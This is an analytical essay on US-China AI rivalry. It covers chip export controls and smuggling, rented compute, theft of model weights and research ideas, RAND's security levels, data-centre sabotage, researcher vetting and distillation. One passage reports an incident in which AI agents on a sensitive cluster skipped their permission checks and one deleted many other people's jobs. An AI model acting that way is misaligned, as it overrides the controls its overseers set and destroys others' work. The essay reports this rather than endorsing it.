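China gets foreign compute by buying chips under licence, smuggling them and renting them abroad. Licensed purchases are the easiest to count. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* reports that American regulators have licensed the sale of almost 900,000 advanced chips to China. Four of the approved buyers, Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of companies with links to the Chinese military. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so if all the approved chips were H200s and reached China, they would add about 900,000 H100-equivalents. But a licence doesn't oblige anybody to ship or buy, and China has restricted imports before, as it did when BIS allowed H20 sales again in 2025.

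Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling into China in two ways. It first added up the cases alleged in American indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It reduced this figure to allow for claims that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of the total. This gave a central estimate of 530,000. The second method used press reports of dozens of dealers selling restricted chips in China. Multiplying the number of dealers by their likely sales gave 700,000.

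Epoch AI's combined estimate of the compute diverted to China is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud and which it thought could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Two sets of allegations also make up about nine tenths of the compute in its list of alleged diversions. One concerns employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

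Trade statistics give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such records often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, found from Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data that restricted chips were still reaching China this year, some of them through universities.

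A stock of 660,000 H100-equivalents would have less than half the compute of Colossus 2 but eight times that of Huawei's data centre in Horinger. Counting smuggled chips also overstates their usefulness, because they arrive in scattered lots and their owners can't easily ask Nvidia for help. Rented chips come in working data centres with power, cooling and engineers, so renting is the better route for a large training run. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

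The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that puts the rented amount at about one million H100-equivalents this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies now have access to about four million H100-equivalents in all. The earlier calculation of the effects of a Taiwan blockade used a figure of 8.4 million, based on the assumption that China had kept its April 2025 share of the world's compute. That figure may therefore be too high.

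These rental figures are uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the 16 million H100-equivalents that the main American cloud companies own, allows for what American laboratories rent, and concludes that Chinese companies could be using from 670,000 to nine million. Cloud companies know who pays them, but they don't publish the totals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington should require them to identify their customers, because otherwise it can't tell whether its rules are working.

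### Megaspeed as a test of enforcement

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia counted the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors. American officials suspect that the company passed chips to China, and the Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation. Nobody has proved that the remaining 50,000 or so processors went to China, and some may have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having reached China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has told Congress that Nvidia broke no trade laws.

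The Entity List names foreign companies that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It also recounts reports that a proposal to add the company to the list stalled for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted action. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after the matter had become a public scandal.

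Enforcement was slow in the Megaspeed case, which involved billions of dollars and a supplier that could count the servers. BIS left a possibly legitimate company under suspicion for months without settling the question. If Megaspeed is guilty, the listing will stop future shipments but won't bring back any chips. Smaller intermediaries would be harder to follow. Licensing has had trouble too. The New York Times reported that Commerce had approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company whose registered office was empty.

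Chinese evasion may also be getting more organised. According to another New York Times report, the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, has made evading controls on AI technology a national priority. If so, BIS must counter a foreign intelligence service as well as profit-seeking dealers.

Even the November rule came from outside BIS, which said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this happen before. A policy that depends so heavily on which officials the president listens to could soften again, especially if China threatens to retaliate.

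### How wide could the gap become?

Rhodium Group published two scenarios on 2 December. In the transactional one, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through large American cloud providers. In the strict one, the United States enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Both require Washington to close the unregulated routes, since renting out chips gives Washington little leverage if Chinese companies can get the same chips elsewhere.

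The ratios in the table set compute installed in the United States against everything Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chip output | 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from six times to 12 times, because China still depends heavily on foreign chips then. By 2030 the gap depends mainly on how many chips China can make for itself. American officials can influence that through controls on chipmaking tools, but they can't stop Chinese chipmakers from learning to use the machines they already have.

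A large ratio of US to Chinese compute is easy to misread, because denying China the same amount of compute raises the ratio much more when China has little of its own. If the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 and growth is slow, China has about six units under strict enforcement and 20 under the transactional policy. If growth is fast, China has 20 under strict enforcement and 33 under the transactional policy. Strict enforcement therefore removes about 13 or 14 units in both cases, but it raises the ratio from five to 17 with slow growth and only from three to five with fast growth.

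The ratio also doesn't show who has the chips. Most American compute serves ordinary customers, and the Chinese government could narrow the gap between the two countries' leading laboratories by putting its chips into one project. Compute that a Chinese company rents in an American data centre seems to count on both sides of the ratio. The Institute for Progress instead compared how much new compute each country would gain in 2026. It calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much as China under a complete export ban with no smuggling, but less than four times as much if Washington approved the B30A, a cut-down version of a newer Nvidia chip. Because these figures cover only one year's additions, a change in policy affects them much faster than it affects the total.

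Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios. The United States would not fully enforce the rules for fear of Chinese retaliation, and China would pursue self-reliance regardless.

### Do the controls make China self-reliant?

Huang and others who want looser controls argue that a ban sends customers to Huawei. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia orders Huawei's chips instead, and the money pays for the next generation. The developer's engineers also have to fix Huawei's software, which they might otherwise never use. That software is one of China's main weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. On this view, selling to China keeps it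 dependent on American chips and lets Washington threaten to cut off supply in a crisis.

WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* reports that Chinese companies made 41% of the AI-server chips shipped in China in 2025. An opinion article from RealClearWire (2025) quotes market analysts at Yole Group as saying that China has been speeding up the development of an independent chip industry since the trade war began. The article adds that China has 21% of the world's capacity for making chips to order, but much of that capacity produces older kinds of chips, so the figure is a poor guide to how many AI processors China can make.

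China wanted to make its own chips before the controls, though, and set up its national chip fund in 2014. Looser American rules can't keep China dependent if its government decides to protect Huawei's market itself. The H20 is stronger evidence of this, because Beijing restricted imports even though Nvidia was willing to sell and Washington had agreed.

More orders are also of limited use to Huawei, which can't make enough chips because it lacks memory and advanced manufacturing capacity. American controls on tools contribute to both shortages. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make four million AI chips in 2027, and still put its output at only 2% of Nvidia's total computing power that year, down from 5% in 2025. Six million chips would raise that share to only about 3%. David Feith, who testified to Congress in June in favour of tighter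 controls, cited a similar estimate of 1% to 2% of American output. Advocates of denial produced these projections, but Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even if it made several times as many chips as they expect.

Rhodium Group's figures allow a rough test of the self-reliance argument. If strict enforcement made Chinese chip output grow quickly, while a transactional policy kept growth slow, the American lead in 2030 would be five to one under either policy. But strict enforcement would have given the United States a much wider lead in 2027. Huang's side could reply that the 2030 lead would be more valuable under the transactional policy, because China would be renting much of its compute from American companies and Washington could cut it off. Under strict enforcement, China would own nearly all of its compute and have factories that could keep adding to it after 2030.

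That is the best argument for renting chips to China. It is a weaker argument for selling them, because Washington can't take back an H200 after selling it. Even renting gives only partial leverage, because a Chinese developer that has finished training a model keeps the weights when the lease ends.

On balance, the evidence favours controls on chipmaking tools and the newest chips, at least for the next two or three years. The controls have probably increased Huawei's sales and Beijing's determination somewhat, but they have reduced the compute available to Chinese developers by much more. The case is less certain over a decade, because if China learns to make advanced chips, it will keep that ability.

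It is harder to show how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. The researcher Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee that China's best models trail America's by several months or more, and blamed both the controls and a shortage of capital. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese developers would therefore have less compute than American developers even without the controls.

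Anthropic's essay *2028* calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese models remain close to American ones because of talent, loopholes and distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic competes with those models, so it has a commercial interest in the policy, just as Nvidia has an interest in sales. Its explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a wide gap could be taken as evidence that the controls work and a narrow one as evidence that they need tightening. Through 2025 and 2026, the United States has had several times as much compute as China, but its models have been only months ahead. Compute could matter more as AI takes over AI research, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas.

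## How would data centres and model weights be protected?

Export controls make it harder for China to train the best models, but a Chinese laboratory could steal the weights of a leading American one. A stolen model needs no training, and a few dozen processors can run a copy of one the size of GPT-4. The laboratory could also steal the research ideas behind the model and use them to build its own. A government that only wanted to stop its rival could attack the rival's data centres.

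### Stealing a model and stealing an idea

Weights are the most concentrated target because a model that may have cost billions of dollars to develop fits on a hard drive. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte. A thief can run the copy immediately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The small size also helps the defender, who can keep a few copies in a few places and watch them closely. But a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, though the practice is declining.

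The techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper are harder to guard, since they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND team consulted 20 experts, who rated careless talk and other human weaknesses as highly feasible routes for every kind of attacker. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the simplest, and participants thought that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

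Researchers at American laboratories told Harris and Harris that a single idea could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Algorithmic efficiency usually improves roughly threefold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress.

A thief would still need chips to use stolen techniques or weights. Suppose an American laboratory has five times the compute of a Chinese one and a secret technique that makes each chip ten times as useful. Its effective compute is 50 times as large. If the Chinese laboratory steals the technique, that lead shrinks to five times. If it steals the weights, it has the same model at once, but it falls behind again when the Americans train the next one. Stolen techniques are therefore most useful to a rival with good engineers and plenty of compute, which can apply them to every later model.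 China has the engineers but is short of chips, so it has reason to want both the techniques and the weights.

### Known thefts

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Insiders can also take secrets to American rivals. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking its secrets to OpenAI.

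Outside hackers are also a threat. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, cites reports that a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. That same year, Chinese state-backed hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. This matters for AI companies because they depend heavily on large cloud providers such as Microsoft.

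Contractors and partners have caused other leaks. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public forum in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key to several of its models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, relays the company's account that the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, that Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and that nobody accessed the weights.

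Laboratory insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former senior intelligence official said that China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. One former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's best weights unnoticed, and said that managers had left both unrepaired for months. The brothers do not name any of these people or identify any stolen model.

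Most publicly known cases involve employees, contractors or mistakes, but they are a poor guide to what spies have taken. A competent intelligence service copies a file and leaves it in place, and a victim that notices may keep quiet. The known cases are good evidence that AI companies have been fairly easy to steal from, but they do little to support the Harrises' view that China already has all of the American laboratories' algorithmic secrets.

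### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 paper by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, gave the industry a common scale for the security of model weights. It lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author of the paper. It also defines five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop.

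| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
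| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Anyone who accepts the survival argument has to aim for SL5. If superintelligence would decide which country dominates, every capable intelligence service would make stealing it its top priority.

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from the leading laboratories, published a first draft of what this would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would put all work on the most dangerous models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights would stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where computers would run only code that staff had tested and signed. Shielded rooms would stop radio signals from leaking out of the equipment. Only people with the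 highest clearance could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even they would work there in pairs.

The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which would protect the weights even if every other defence failed. Over an ordinary data-centre link of ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. If the only link out carried one megabit a second, copying would take 93 days, giving guards a good chance of noticing. Researchers could still work with the model, because the link would carry about 20,000 words of text a second. But it could not serve millions of customers, so a model in an enclave would be useful mainly for internal research.

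The same limit would obstruct a national project, which would have to train across many sites and move huge amounts of data between them. Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to carry any data above the limit on encrypted drives. They admit that this might make training across several sites infeasible, and suggest a speculative alternative in which couriers synchronise the sites once a day. Unless somebody solves this problem, a government may have to choose between the largest possible training run and the strongest protection for the resulting weights.

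Hardware is another obstacle. The draft calls for chips that resist physical tampering and keep a model encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. Today's AI chips fall short of this, and manufacturers need years to add such features. Buyers would also have to check components for tampering, which is harder with the foreign supply chains described earlier. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

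### What the laboratories have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is enough protection against criminals but not against states. This is an outsider's judgement, and the companies publish only part of what they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that their safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits.

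Anthropic has published more about its security than most developers. It uses its own scale, and its current standard, ASL-3, is not the same as RAND's SL3. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, according to the history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier wording had left only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state outside the standard's scope, while the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. In its August risk report, the company acknowledges that it cannot stop state attackers who use previously unknown flaws, and it believes no other frontier developer can either.

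Its controls are still substantial and include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a ban on unapproved software. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident that exposed a gap in monitoring. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster. Agents working on the task skipped their permission checks, and one deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic found out because of the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. The same gap might also have hidden a careful spy.

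Other companies disclose less. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a critical review of their plans, notes that Google DeepMind recommends security from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's abilities, with SL4 for once AI research runs largely without people. The review finds no details that would make those plans credible, and Google DeepMind calls them only recommendations.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 for any developer whose AI can automate AI research, but the company won't commit to this alone. It argues that if careful developers stop to improve their security and others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that an earlier version of the policy promised a pause if the company couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic's argument has some force, since a laboratory that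 falls behind loses influence, but it also gives every laboratory a reason to wait for the others.

If current forecasts are right, the first models that could automate AI research will exist before any laboratory can protect them from a state determined to steal them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) called it plausible that AI could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The roadmap set July 2027 as the target for a broad improvement in the company's security. As of May, Anthropic was also sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The SL5 Task Force's target is later still.

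Money alone is unlikely to close that gap. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that each extra layer of protection costs a company much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. Companies also have no counterintelligence service and no access to secret information about foreign spies. IFP, the Washington think tank that estimated China's use of rented chips, has proposed a national sprint towards SL5. Such a sprint would have to start soon. Specialists told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings, because nobody can add the necessary shielding and isolation to an existing data centre.

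### Attacks on the buildings

Nevo and colleagues wrote about theft, but a data centre that is well protected against thieves can still be easy to wreck. Harris and Harris looked into this in November 2024 by touring a working data centre that housed a large cloud company's AI chips. Former special-forces operators and intelligence professionals went with them and asked questions the owners had apparently not considered, such as who had made the fire alarms.

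One operator estimated that an attacker with the right parts could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. When the brothers asked how long the site would take to reopen after such an attack, its head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." From this they conclude that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could idle a $2 billion site for more than six months. They add that simple, cheap changes to the building would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

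Outsiders can't check this claim because the brothers rightly blacked out the method and the component, and named neither the site nor the people they quoted. They also want the government to build secure facilities, so they had reason to pick a striking example. The length of the shutdown is the most believable detail, since equipment such as transformers takes so long to replace. The price is less certain because it rests on a quick estimate that assumed the attacker already had the parts. The estimate also seems to leave out the cost of training people, studying the site and getting away.

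Even if the claim is right, the owner would lose about $250 million, not $2 billion, because an idle half-year wastes about an eighth of the chips' life if they are useful for four years. That is still more than 8,000 times the cost of the attack. In a race, the six-month delay could hurt more than the financial loss, because it is about as long as the whole American lead.

In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, also damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and further damage from the water used to fight the fires. It advised customers to move their work to other regions. These were commercial cloud sites serving ordinary businesses, so a company can't assume that having civilian customers will protect its data centres from attack.

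The Gulf strikes are better evidence about sites near a hostile state than about those in Texas or Tennessee. Iran had cheap drones within range, whereas an attacker in the United States would have to smuggle people or equipment into position. But several American companies are planning very large AI data centres in the Gulf, where land, energy and money are plentiful. The strikes are a strong argument for keeping the most important training runs elsewhere.

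Owners can make sabotage harder with barriers, spare parts stored off site and more than one source of power, but no private company can stop a missile. Harris and Harris therefore set the modest goal of making defences good enough that only an attack too large to disguise would succeed, so that the victim would know whom to retaliate against. A state might still risk retaliation if it thought its rival was about to win, which is why some strategists treat the threat of sabotage as a form of deterrence.

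Protection against theft can also make sabotage more damaging. Keeping all the weights in one isolated building gives spies fewer opportunities, but it also means that a bomber needs to hit only one target. A finished model could survive an attack if its owner kept an encrypted copy of the weights in a distant vault, but a million chips can't be backed up in this way.

### What security costs in research

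Strict security slows research because researchers learn from one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting ideas from the most capable states would mean restricting remote work, travel and communication, and dividing staff into groups that know little about one another's work. They think these measures would disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would, since ideas are spread throughout a laboratory.

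Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead and strict security slows its research by a quarter. After a year, the laboratory will have lost three months of its lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of theft by more than 50 percentage points. The Harrises, who believe that the laboratories are already penetrated, would readily accept that trade-off, while someone who put the risk of theft at 20% would not. This calculation leaves out thieves who want the model for terrorism or crime. Including them would strengthen the case for security, even at a laboratory with no lead to protect.

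It also assumes that the security works. The Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos had guards, fences and censored mail, yet at least three people there passed secrets to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied an American design.

Staff might leave too. A secure site would probably be far from San Francisco, and Harris and Harris describe personnel checks that include handing over private phones and laptops for review. They suspect that many of the best researchers would accept these conditions because they see the work as a calling. Nobody has tested that at a frontier laboratory. A company that tightened its rules first could lose people to a competitor with looser ones. If the same rules applied to every laboratory, staff would have no such competitor to join, at least within the United States.

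### Chinese-born researchers

American AI depends on immigrants, especially people from China. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of research staff at frontier laboratories were born abroad.

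The argument for special care with these researchers is that even a scientist who is entirely loyal to an American employer may have parents in China whom the authorities can punish. Former intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that Chinese agents typically start with small penalties, such as limits on a relative's career or health care, and can go on to imprisonment. By their account, the pressure also falls on American citizens of Chinese descent. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June 2026 that China's campaign to steal technology combined hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment. On this view, an employer that ignores family ties out of politeness leaves its staff exposed to blackmail.

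Others at the hearing objected to treating a whole population as suspects. John Yang, who leads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Suspecting people because of their origin punishes them for where they or their parents were born, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. If five in a thousand Chinese-born researchers were passing secrets, a ban on all of them would remove 995 innocent people for every five spies. It would also miss spies from elsewhere. Of the three best-known Soviet sources at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs was born in Germany, and Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were New Yorkers.

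The United States has driven talent away like this before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government accused him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. It let him go to China in 1955, where he led the development of the country's missiles. Under the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, several cases against academics collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States and found that about six in ten had thought about leaving the country. Researchers who leave for Chinese laboratories take their knowledge with them, which is the loss that the suspicion was meant to prevent.

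Even the Harrises want faster and better vetting rather than a ban, along with wider use of an existing programme that lets American national laboratories employ foreigners on sensitive work. Thiergart and colleagues would sort staff by what they can access, with deeper checks and closer monitoring for those with the most access to the weights. They are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without the government. American law generally forbids employers from rejecting applicants because of their national origin, and companies can't see intelligence files.

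Vetting employees by their access and by the leverage a foreign government could have over them is fairer than vetting by birthplace, and more likely to find the people at risk. It would still burden those with family in China the most. A laboratory could reduce that burden by promising that anyone who reports foreign pressure will keep their job and get help, since people who expect to be dismissed have a strong reason to stay silent. The number of people affected depends on what the laboratory wants to protect. Few employees need direct access to the weights, so the laboratory could vet those few very thoroughly. Protecting its ideas to the same standard would require vetting almost every researcher.

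## Can a country keep its models' abilities and training data to itself?

Rivals could match a laboratory's best model within months even if the laboratory guarded its weights perfectly. They can read published research, hire people who helped build the model, and start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They can also buy access to the laboratory's model and train their own on its answers.

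Knowing that an idea works is sometimes enough for a competitor to reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. DeepSeek published the weights and described its method, so American laboratories could learn from R1 too. Employees who change jobs also take with them details that papers leave out, and California law makes it very hard for an employer to stop an engineer from joining a competitor.

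### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described the method in 2015 as a way to make a small model that is cheap to run behave like a large one, and developers routinely use it on their own models. They send the teacher many questions, discard the bad answers, and train the student to predict the remaining answers word by word. The penalty for each word is −ln(q), where q is the probability the student assigned to the teacher's word. The penalty is 2.3 if that probability was 10%, and 0.1 if it was 90%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty.

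The method works well for skills that a written answer shows in full, such as solving a mathematics problem in steps or using a programming tool. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's answers and other examples. One with 32 billion weights scored 73% on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers.

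Distillation is worse at transferring broad knowledge and the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were nearly as good as ChatGPT's, but tests showed that the models had mostly picked up its confident style and had improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover.

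A company that sells access to a model can't easily stop others from training their own models on its answers, because the answers are what it sells. Copying is also cheap, since ten billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000 at $25 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to China and forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, but a buyer can go through an intermediary. Developers can hide most of a model's reasoning and show only a summary, which removes the best training material but also makes it harder for honest customers to check the model's work.

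### The September accusation

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote that since late 2024 these companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The White House had made similar charges in an April memo, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited when it opened an inquiry into Chinese models.

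The agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a rival's training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and might never learn why.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Epoch AI dates the release of R1 to January 2025, GPT-5 to August and Sonnet 4.5 to September. DeepSeek was still releasing new versions of V3 that December, and those could have been distilled from both models, so the advisory may be wrong only about the dates.

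The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is too short to build a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, so if the charge is true, Moonshot probably used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, when developers improve skills such as coding.

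The best defence of the Chinese companies is that distillation is a standard technique. The American agencies call it "legitimate and useful", but object to the scale of the Chinese companies' distillation, their disguised accounts and their breach of the sellers' terms. Others consider the complaint hypocritical. When OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, Gizmodo remarked that OpenAI was itself "infamous for taking content from across the web without permission".

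It is harder to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The agencies wrote that distillation made developing a frontier model much quicker and cheaper. In April, Mahmood argued before the House Select Committee on China that the country's successes should increasingly be seen as the product of a state-backed campaign to extract American technology. But the committee wrote the same month that Beijing has "some of the best AI engineering talent in the world".

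DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1% of the total. But a small amount of data late in training can have a large effect, so the quantity doesn't settle the question. Developers in other countries provide better evidence. Many could have bought the same answers, but few have come as close to the American frontier as Chinese developers, perhaps partly because some obeyed the terms of use. Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies time and money, but they needed skilled engineers and a strong model of their own to benefit from it.

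### How many months behind is China?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, measured as the time since the best American model reached the best Chinese model's current level.

An average over several years can hide recent changes in the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones. The Mozilla Foundation reached the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) put China's possible gap at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

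The lag is similar in hacking, the ability that most worries governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the gap has broadly held. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The model matched one that Anthropic had released in June. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months.

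Seven months is therefore still a reasonable single figure for the gap, though anything from four to nine months is plausible. All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. The leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between the laboratories themselves may be wider.

Headlines about test scores are a poor guide to how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell to a record low of 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. Two months later, 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Claude Fable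 5.2, compared with a gap of four points in January.

Much of that change came from the test itself, because Artificial Analysis revised its index during the year to give more weight to complex tasks and to questions it keeps private. On the revised index, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. At that unusually fast American pace, 18 points would represent only three or four months of progress. The gap in points can therefore grow when the leader speeds up, even if its lead in months stays the same.

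Tests with private questions matter because developers can prepare for public ones. On 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The American and British governments then tested its hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Distillation would be expected to produce a model that does well on familiar tests and badly on harder ones, but so would preparing for the familiar tests.

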